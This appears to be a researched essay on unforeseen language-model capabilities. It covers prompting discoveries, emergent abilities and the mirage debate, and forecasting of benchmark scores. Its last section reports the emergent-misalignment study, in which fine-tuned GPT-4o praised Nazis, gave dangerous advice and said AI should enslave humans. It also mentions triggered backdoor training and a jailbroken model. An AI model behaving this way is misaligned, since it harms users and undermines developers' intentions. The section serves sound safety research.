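# Unforeseen capabilities and effects of language models, and how far they have outrun expectations

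## Unknown unknowns, wrong forecasts and how to tell them apart

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do programs that write software or search the web for a user. People have predicted how high these models would score on an exam, when they would prove an open theorem, and whether they would flood elections with propaganda. Some predictions were too low and some too high. Other developments were unknown unknowns, possibilities that the people concerned never thought of, so there is no prediction to check.

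A wrong forecast and an unknown unknown can feel similar when the news arrives, but they call for different remedies. Someone whose numerical estimate was wrong can examine and adjust the method behind it, while someone who never considered the question needs a better way of coming up with questions.

### How developers make a language model and how people use it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each word in an enormous quantity of text from the words before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its "weights", to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but not especially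 good at doing what a user wants, so developers train it further in a second stage, post-training. They give it example answers to imitate and reward it for answers that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right, they also reward it for correct answers.

People then use the model by writing a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can make a big difference. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube". Another worked through the clues and considered a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it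 a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. An agent pursues a goal through many steps with much less human supervision.

A payroll program does what its programmers specified, so its manual can list every function. A language model has no such fixed list, because it picks up whatever helps it to predict text, including some arithmetic, translation, law and programming. Users can also give it a new task just by describing the task in a prompt. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) noted in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights where its predecessor had 1.5 billion, could do this although nobody had trained it to or anticipated that it would. They also found it easier to reason about the social impact of one system with known users than about the impact of the underlying model, which people could adapt to "any number of unforeseen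 downstream systems".

### Capability and effect

Discussions of AI surprises often don't distinguish capabilities from effects. A capability is something a model can do if somebody prompts, trains or equips it well enough. An effect is something that happens in the world because people use the model.

One success under fair conditions shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with that prompt and those tools. A better prompt may work later. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and a capability can exist for some time before elicitation reveals it.

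A model's effects depend on its capabilities, but also on price, law, habit, competing products, and how other people respond. Bommasani and colleagues similarly distinguished research on a model from its deployment, and attributed the direct social impact to deployment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In their medical example, drawn from evidence published before December 2025, systems diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings but lacked the consistency that clinical work requires.

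A modest capability can also have large effects. Current models can easily write a passable school essay, and their widespread use by students has put the validity of existing school and university assessments in doubt. A forecaster can therefore be right about what a model will be able to do and still be wrong about the effects, or not foresee them at all.

### Three ways for an expectation to miss

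People can misjudge how large something will be or when it will happen. They may also have no expectation because no one asked the question.

An error about the size of a change and an error about its date are often the same error. If scores on a test rise by ten points a year, a forecast that is twenty points too low for a given year also predicts that year's actual score two years too late. In general, the error in time is the error in size divided by the rate of change, so where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in the level becomes a very large error in the date. A forecast of an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the proof of a theorem, can be wrong only about the date, unless the event never happens. For an effect such as a gain in productivity, people usually argue about the size.

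Failing to consider a possibility is different in kind from misjudging its probability. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, two philosophers of decision-making, imagines a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.1 to its leaving the cactus alone. If the moth leaves the cactus alone, she has been unlucky or overconfident, but she had considered that outcome and can revise her beliefs in the ordinary way. If she instead sees a moth settle on a native plant and realizes that the moth might itself become a pest, neither of her probabilities covers that possibility. She has to revise her list of possible outcomes before she can assign probabilities again. Coming to consider a new possibility is awareness growth, as opposed to learning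 which of the known possibilities is true.

The story is based on fact. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, and it destroyed the cactus. Some other pest controls introduced there ended badly, so failing to ask a question can cause harm but doesn't always.

Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A person can therefore be unaware of ideas beyond anyone's reach at the time, like the electron before the late nineteenth century, and also of things she would have thought of on a better day. For language models, this broad definition seems more useful than a narrow one, because many of the possibilities people overlooked could have been stated in plain words, but nobody had stated them.

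### Why unawareness is neither a low probability nor a vague one

The best-known attempt to separate kinds of ignorance about the future is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where we know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to group in this way, such as when a manufacturer estimates future demand. He even argued that measurable risk is in effect no uncertainty at all, but he thought people still turn their opinions about unique situations into rough odds and act on them. Almost in passing, he added a further category of events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it hardly makes sense to call them errors of judgement.

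The popular vocabulary of known and unknown unknowns comes from a press conference that Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, gave on 12 February 2002. In CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, which we know we know; known unknowns, which we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, which we do not know we do not know. Asked whether the matter of Iraq was an unknown unknown, he declined to say. It was at worst a known unknown, because the reporter had just asked about it. Rumsfeld later gave clearer examples in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. The exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme was a known unknown to American officials, and he counted the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an unknown unknown.

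Knight's risk and most of his uncertainty both fall under Rumsfeld's known unknowns. In both cases people know what the question is, but under risk they have more reliable probabilities for the answers. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the economic literature, explains unawareness by extending Knight's distinction. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, she can list them but struggles to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, her list is incomplete.

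It is tempting to say that a possibility nobody has considered simply has probability zero for them. An example from Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows why that does not work. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and there are three contracts, otherwise identical:

- Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of any lawsuit.
- Under contract 2 the seller bears it.
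- Under contract 3 the seller bears it, but the buyer owes the seller extra money if no lawsuit comes.

A buyer who cares only about expected cost compares *pL*, 0 and (1 − *p*)*c* for contracts 1, 2 and 3, where *p* is her probability of a lawsuit, *L* is the lawsuit's cost and *c* is the extra payment. If she is certain that no lawsuit will come, *p* = 0. She is then indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but avoids contract 3, because she expects to owe *c*. A buyer who has missed the clauses and never thought about lawsuits is indifferent among all three, because she considers neither a lawsuit nor the absence of one. No value of *p* produces that pattern, since *p* would have to be both 0 and 1.

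A vague probability is something else again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks how confident one should be that average global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Perhaps 0.75, but why not 0.75001? A person who can't answer still has the question in view. She can gather data, buy insurance, or give a range in place of a number. Someone who has never thought of the question can do none of this about it in particular, although she may well suspect that her list has gaps. (Formal models of unawareness try to make use of that suspicion.)

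### Unknown to whom?

People can be unaware of a possibility that others have considered. In another of Schipper's examples, a firm's shares are worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each of them faces an unknown unknown, though between them they have thought of both possibilities.

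Whole societies can be in the same position. Scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate through the greenhouse effect, but the harm from emissions became widely known only in the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the climate played no part in the choice between hydropower and imported coal. The people who chose hydropower were arguably right, but they didn't know that lower emissions were one of the best reasons for it.

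The claim that nobody saw something coming is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a group. Model developers, risk researchers, schoolteachers and legislators read different things and worry about different things. One group may have debated a possibility for a decade while another has never considered it, and the group that had the idea is not always the one that can act on it.

### Four questions for each case

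To classify a surprise, one needs to ask who expected what and when they recorded it, what happened, whether anyone had asked the question beforehand, and why the expectation was wrong.

The record of an expectation should predate the outcome, because people's recollections shift once they know what happened. A published probability is the best evidence, a remark in an essay is acceptable, and a memory of what "everyone" thought is worth little. The outcome has to be measured on the same scale as the expectation, so a forecast about jobs has to be checked against figures on jobs, not test scores. Whether anyone had asked the question beforehand is the hardest thing to establish, since failing to find an earlier mention doesn't prove that none exists. It is also easy to give an earlier mention too much credit. Bommasani and colleagues were right to warn about unforeseen systems, but they named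 no particular system, and it would be odd to credit them with predicting each one that later appeared. An expectation may have been wrong because of a bad extrapolation, a capability that nobody had yet elicited, or users who behaved in ways nobody had pictured, and these problems don't all have the same solution.

Even with good answers to all four questions, a collection of surprises is not a fair sample of expectations, because journalists and researchers have more reason to write about a surprise than about a forecast that came true. Suppose well-calibrated forecasters make 1,000 forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and 900 come true. If half of the 100 failures get written up but only one in a hundred of the successes, a reader will find 50 failures and 9 successes, and will conclude that forecasters are wrong about 85% of the time. Looking at whole sets of forecasts, where they exist,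 corrects for this, provided the sets include the dull forecasts and those where less happened than people predicted. The same correction isn't possible for questions nobody thought to ask, because there is no full set of them, and any that still haven't come up are missing from every list.

Hindsight makes past surprises look smaller than they were. Once people know a result, the path to it looks obvious, and they find it hard to remember how uncertain it seemed before. A modern reader who has heard of pest controls that went wrong sees at once that the conservationist should have worried about native plants. This bias works against selective reporting, which makes surprises look more common, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. The best protection against hindsight is a dated forecast written before the result was known.

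## Prompting abilities discovered after GPT-3 was trained

OpenAI published its description of GPT-3 in May 2020. Over the next two years, people got GPT-3 and other large models to do things that the first tests had not revealed, sometimes by adding a single sentence to the prompt. A new prompt does not change a model's weights, so any difference in its scores before and after comes from how it was prompted.

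### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples in the prompt instead. For instance, a user can type some English phrases with their French translations, then a new English phrase, and the model continues the pattern by translating it. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot prompting and typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as the prompt could hold. They also tested GPT-3 with one example, and with only an instruction, which they called zero-shot.

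GPT-2, GPT-3's 2019 predecessor, had shown only traces of this ability. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage, where the best systems scored more than 35 points higher. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA with an instruction alone and 85 with examples. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, matching the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, including two of reading comprehension.

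OpenAI's researchers probably knew before training GPT-3 that it might be capable of few-shot prompting, but not how well it would work. Brown and colleagues knew about GPT-2's weak results, thought it plausible that a larger model would do much better, and presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. They published the hypothesis together with the results, so it doesn't count as a dated forecast. Still, Bommasani and colleagues' statement that nobody had anticipated the skill seems too strong. So does the broader claim by Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, that no one had imagined models acquiring such a range of abilities, if it is applied to few-shot prompting itself. It was much less clear what else the model could do with a suitable prompt.

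### Asking for written steps

Large models remained poor at problems that take several steps, and making them larger did not help much. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added working to the examples in the prompt. An ordinary example gives only a question and its answer, such as how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three (11). Their version also includes the steps, that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is 11. The model then writes out its own working for the next question. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. A model answered 27 after ordinary examples and 9, the right answer, after worked ones.

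The researchers wrote eight such examples and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022).

The reasoning steps apparently have to come before the answer and have some content. To test whether a longer answer helps merely by giving the model more computation, Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation the problem called for. This did no better than ordinary prompting, and neither did asking for the reasoning after the answer. They also read 50 solutions in which a model had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in 48. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical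 steps and often scored worse than without it.

Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples altogether. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. These were the scores with and without it:

| Model and test | Instruction only | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
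| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| PaLM, MultiArith | 25.5% | 66.1% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

The same GPT-3 model scored only 15.6% on GSM8K when given eight ordinary examples, far less than with the five-word sentence. The wording mattered a lot. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while a remark about a good restaurant nearby gave 17.5%, about the same as adding nothing. The five-word sentence brought no clear gain on two tests of common sense.

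The GPT-3 figures come from a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, on data up to June 2021, so by themselves they do not show what the 2020 model could do. However, Kojima and colleagues also found large gains with the original GPT-3, so it could have done much better on these problems all along.

Researchers seem not to have tested for this ability, rather than to have forecast it too low. Brown and colleagues defined three conditions that differed in the number of examples in the prompt, but not in whether the model wrote out its working. Wei and colleagues did vary that, but they reported no scores without examples because they took it for granted that a model needed some. The idea was within reach, since Reynolds and McDonell, whom Kojima and colleagues credit, had in 2021 used a sentence asking a model to split a simple arithmetic problem into steps. They had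 not measured its effect across tasks. When Kojima and colleagues measured it, a model prompted with that sentence scored 72.2% on MultiArith.

Scores on these problems climbed steeply as models grew if the models wrote out steps, but stayed nearly flat if they didn't. The flat scores in earlier tests were therefore partly a result of the prompt, and someone extrapolating from them would have wrongly concluded that larger models would not help.

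### A predictable average and unpredictable abilities

The loss of these models during pre-training was already very predictable. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, the loss on that token is −log *p*, which is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates average loss to the model's size and the amount of training data and computation. In its simplest form, the reducible part of the loss is *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is computation and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies that part of the loss by the same factor, which would be about 0.89 if *b* were 0.05.

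Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can calculate fairly precisely how much making a model larger will reduce its loss, which makes the investment less risky, but can't predict which new tasks the model will be able to do. They compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Any single task makes up a tiny part of the text a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly with little effect on the average loss.

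When adding two three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing gives 25%. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30% on it, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

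Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that because users can type anything, some of a model's abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to type the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that used GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get GPT-3 to discuss any topic, so the game's makers had in effect given them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases like addition. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

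Word in Context is a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's architecture or the way it learned, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Their explanation turned out to be wrong. Google's PaLM had the same general design as GPT-3 and beat chance with 540 billion weights, so more scale seems to have been enough, at least for this test.

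Wei, Tay and colleagues stress that the model size at which an ability appears can change. Better data or better elicitation can lower it. Fine-tuning models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million weights, whereas GPT-3, answering directly, needed 13 billion to add even three-digit numbers with any success.

### The objection that the scoring creates the jumps

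In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. A model may improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Suppose an answer consists of *L* steps, for instance the digits of a long sum, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every step is right. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability of that is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

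accuracy ≈ *p*<sup>*L*</sup>

For an answer with ten steps this gives the following:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The first increase, from 0.5 to 0.8, is a big improvement in the underlying skill but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. The last two, from 0.8 to 0.95, total half as much but add 49 points. The expected number of wrong steps, *L*(1 − *p*), falls linearly as *p* rises, with no such jump.

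A model's loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the correct token, so its exact-match accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is about exp(−*L* × loss). The smooth fall in loss that scaling laws describe can therefore produce an accuracy curve that looks flat and then rises steeply as models grow. The rise comes at a larger model size when the answer is longer.

Small test sets can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.5 gets about one ten-step answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher would probably report that the model can't do the task at all.

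Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the approximation works reasonably well for the addition figures above. If we crudely treat each sum as three independent digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which is still a large improvement but a much less abrupt one.

Scores on multiple-choice questions can jump in a similar way, even though the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The same change moves the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and 1, only from 0.26 to 0.24.

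"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. GPT-3 models of four sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, and the same outputs were scored twice. Exact-match accuracy jumped for the longer answers, but the number of corrections needed to repair each answer fell smoothly as the models grew. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The paper also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. For LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were public, the jumps examined disappeared under the Brier score. Image-recognition networks also showed sudden jumps when they received credit only for classifying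 every image in a group correctly.

Chance alone would also make improvement look sudden in a few cases, because more than 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models make some 88,000 combinations.

### What survives the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but did not claim that models cannot have such abilities. They could not query several of the models involved, including PaLM.

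Wei, Tay and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument a year earlier. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues can fairly reply that the multiple-choice rule has a threshold of its own, but it doesn't follow that every jump has this cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 and 2026 for the conclusion that well-chosen measures remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. Quanta Magazine also reported other scientists' view that the 2023 paper does not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

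Another reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one bad line may stop a program from running. For someone who depends on the result, going from 11% to 60% is a real change even if the underlying skill improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want from the model.

Even when the two views agree about past results, forecasting can still be difficult. Knowing that accuracy is about *p*<sup>10</sup>, where *p* is the accuracy on each step, helps only if one can forecast *p* very well. Someone who expects *p* to be 0.90 when it turns out to be 0.95 will predict 35% accuracy and see 60%, so an error of 5 points in *p* becomes an error of 25 points in overall accuracy. Wei, Tay and colleagues similarly noted that they could not tell from a smoothly falling loss at what model size the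 jump would come.

Both sides' arguments about emergence apply only to abilities for which a test existed. To calculate *p*, a researcher needs a task, a set of questions and the correct answers. The early results did not show the effect of asking for written steps because the researchers had not tried it, and a smoother scoring rule would not have revealed it. The dispute is almost entirely about predicting whether a given model will acquire a specified ability, which Nolfi distinguishes from predicting the full set of abilities that models could acquire.

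Nolfi guesses that models' abilities are limited to kinds that humans already have, because models learn by predicting human text, though a model might exceed people at them. He says this limit doesn't apply to systems that learn by trial and error, such as a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. His conclusion is therefore weaker for recent models, because rewarding them for correct answers in post-training is a form of trial and error. Even if the limit holds, it doesn't identify which abilities a model has, and a person or an automated search would still have to try the particular inputs that bring an ability out.

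### How well researchers can now predict test scores

Since 2022, researchers have become better at predicting abilities that have tests, though their success depends heavily on the conditions. A scaling law for average loss does not automatically translate into one for test scores. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

Predictions are best when they extend only slightly beyond the data. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from the first 20% of a model's training run. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve relating score to loss, was off by 3.56 points even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. These errors are small, but many of the scores change little. On the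 main tests, always guessing a task's average score from the training data would have been off by only 2 to 9 points. The standard method's error was about four times larger on unfamiliar families of models than on new runs of familiar ones.

The gap in computation between the models tested and the model being forecast matters more when the forecaster has only smaller models to work from. The three critics of emergence tried such forecasts themselves in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025). They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and predicted the largest model's success on a sample of GSM8K problems from versions trained with less computation. For most settings, the forecasts were reliable only if the most heavily trained of these versions had used at least about a hundredth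 of the target's computation. The relative error then levelled off at around 10%, measured on the logarithm of the success rate. For a true success rate of 10%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 8% or 13%.

Changes in training methods are another source of error. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what scores developers can reach after post-training, given the amount of computation used in pre-training. From thousands of openly available models, they estimated a line that 98% of scores should fall below, then tested it on models from the following period. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the line was within two percentage points of 98%, though this doesn't measure how large the errors in individual scores were. On hard competition mathematics, later models exceeded the line more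 often than intended because developers were getting better results from the same computation. The test was also fairly easy, since each new period lasted only three months and the comparison covered only the range of computation already observed.

The hardest case is the one that started the argument about emergence, when every small model scores close to zero. A steep curve and a shallow one fit a row of zeros equally well. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this by making the test easier in measured amounts. They show the model part of a correct solution, or blank out some of its words, or let a stronger model influence each token. Small models then score above zero. The researchers fit a single curve in which the score depends on

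*b*<sub>1</sub>*C* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*H* + *b*<sub>3</sub>,

where *C* is the logarithm of the model's scale (computation or number of weights), *H* is the amount of help, and the *b*'s are constants. More help and more scale can thus substitute for each other at a constant rate. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

In one trial, researchers predicted a model's GSM8K score using models with at most a thousandth of its computation. The actual score was 25.9%. The forecast with hints came within 3 points, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. The worst standard forecast predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

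That success depended on careful set-up. In the GSM8K experiments, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies of most models from different random starting points and averaged the results, but 10.2 points when they used only the original copies. A company whose training runs are expensive may not want to repeat even the cheaper ones. Lourie and colleagues found a related problem in predicting loss itself. With models of 4 to 34 million weights, they saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

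Even when models score zero on a task, measuring how well they predict a good solution can help forecast later performance. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models expert solutions and measured how well they predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the steps before it. Extrapolating from these measurements roughly halved the forecasting error over an 18-fold range of computation.

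Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect, while a combination of Patel and colleagues' measures reached 0.81. Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities. The two results are compatible because that finding holds only for models pre-trained on the same data, and Patel and colleagues compared different model families with different post-training.

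Both hints and expert-solution measures require worked solutions to the test problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect this requirement to become harder to meet as models improve, because fewer problems will be too difficult for the models and still have solutions that people can check.

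## Emergent misalignment, a result researchers did not expect

Methods for predicting test scores can only be used for tests that already exist. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* a result that nobody seems to have been testing for. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, to write insecure computer code, and the model then also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions. The researchers called the spread from one narrow bad habit to many others "emergent misalignment". Nature published a later version of the work in 2026.

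### Training on insecure code

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user who seems to be a beginner asks for code, for instance to copy a file, and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what to do when bored or which historical figures to invite to dinner. It often gave ordinary answers, such as inviting Gandhi and Martin Luther King. At other times it invited leading Nazis, gave a bored user advice that could kill, or wrote that AI should enslave humans.

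The supplement to the Nature version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports that another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. An answer below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers left out answers that scored below 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count.

The model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a larger set they had fixed in advance, according to an interview with the paper's senior author, Owain Evans, on the podcast AXRP (2025). The 6% is the fairer estimate, because the eight questions were ones that brought out the bad behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts.

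To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on several other datasets:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | 20% (selected questions), 6% (questions fixed in advance) |
| Secure code in reply to nearly the same requests | None, or 1 to 2% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none |
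| Compliance with harmful requests | Very few |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Only when the trigger appears |
| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Some, if the question resembles the training data in format |

Training on secure code did not cause the effect, so training on code is not enough. Neither did training on the security-class data, which contained the same insecure code as the original and differed only in the users' requests, so the wording of the code alone can't be the cause either. The effect seems to depend on whether the answer could harm a user who hadn't asked for anything harmful. The fourth dataset produced a "jailbroken" model, which helps with requests it would normally refuse. By contrast, the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but volunteered harmful answers to innocent ones.

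The effect varied a lot between models. GPT-4o-mini showed almost none, and the newer GPT-4.1 showed more than GPT-4o. In the review file that Nature published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley cites a later study that found a rate of 48% for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code.

### An accidental discovery

The researchers were working on another project, about whether a model can describe habits it picked up in fine-tuning. They wanted one more habit to test, and Evans suggested a dataset of insecure code from an older Anthropic paper. The model trained on it reported that it sometimes wrote code with vulnerabilities. The researchers also asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, and it gave itself much lower scores than the original model did.

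Jan Betley, the first author, wondered whether the low rating was accurate and tried questions unrelated to code. Evans told AXRP that he was sceptical at first, because fine-tuning on a very narrow task might have broken the model and made its answers random. That suspicion led to many of the comparisons in the table. The researchers had no theory that predicted the result, and they called it "a coincidental discovery" on a slide in their conference talk.

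Until the low self-ratings appeared, the researchers running the experiment had not considered that training a model on insecure code could make it broadly misaligned. Because almost nobody else knew the result yet, they then had an unusual opportunity to find out what other researchers expected.

### The survey before publication

Before releasing the paper, Betley and colleagues gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible experiments and outcomes, and the respondents did not know what the team had found. Evans reported in his announcement, reproduced in *On Emergent Misalignment*, that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the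 respondents as AI safety researchers.

Several people responded to the paper by calling the result obvious. One argued that the team had deliberately trained a model to undermine human interests in one area, so broader misalignment was a straightforward consequence. Evans replied that the surveyed researchers, who had not seen the results, did not expect them. The critic accepted this but disagreed with those researchers.

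The respondents answered before they knew the result, so hindsight bias could not have affected their ratings. The researchers also mixed the real findings with other results, because respondents who saw only the real ones could have guessed what the team had found and might have rated those findings as more expected, or as more surprising to be polite.

The evidence has large gaps. Evans didn't give the number of respondents in his short summary, and he called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' 2026 interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He also didn't give ratings for the other items on the list, so a reader can't tell how far the real results stood out from them. If the respondents were mostly safety researchers, then people who study data poisoning (where an attacker corrupts a model's training data) might have answered differently.

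Surprise ratings also don't correspond to fixed probabilities, since "highly surprising" could mean a chance of one in ten to one person and one in a thousand to another. Details complicate the ratings further, because a detailed outcome is less probable than the general pattern it belongs to. If a respondent took broad misalignment seriously enough to give it a 20% chance, and thought there was a 10% chance that it would include praise of Hitler if it occurred, the detailed result would have a probability of only 2%.

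The survey also could not measure whether anyone would have thought of the result unprompted, because the respondents read it on the list. Even after reading it, they apparently thought it unlikely. The best evidence that people had not considered the possibility is that researchers found the effect by accident and that there was no published prediction of it. 80,000 Hours asked Evans whether anyone had predicted the effect theoretically, and he knew of no model or argument that did.

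### Explanations offered afterwards

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning changed the character the model plays. After post-training, a model normally writes as a helpful assistant, who would be unlikely to slip a security flaw into a beginner's program. A malicious assistant would be more likely to, so making the character somewhat more malicious helps the model match its fine-tuning data.

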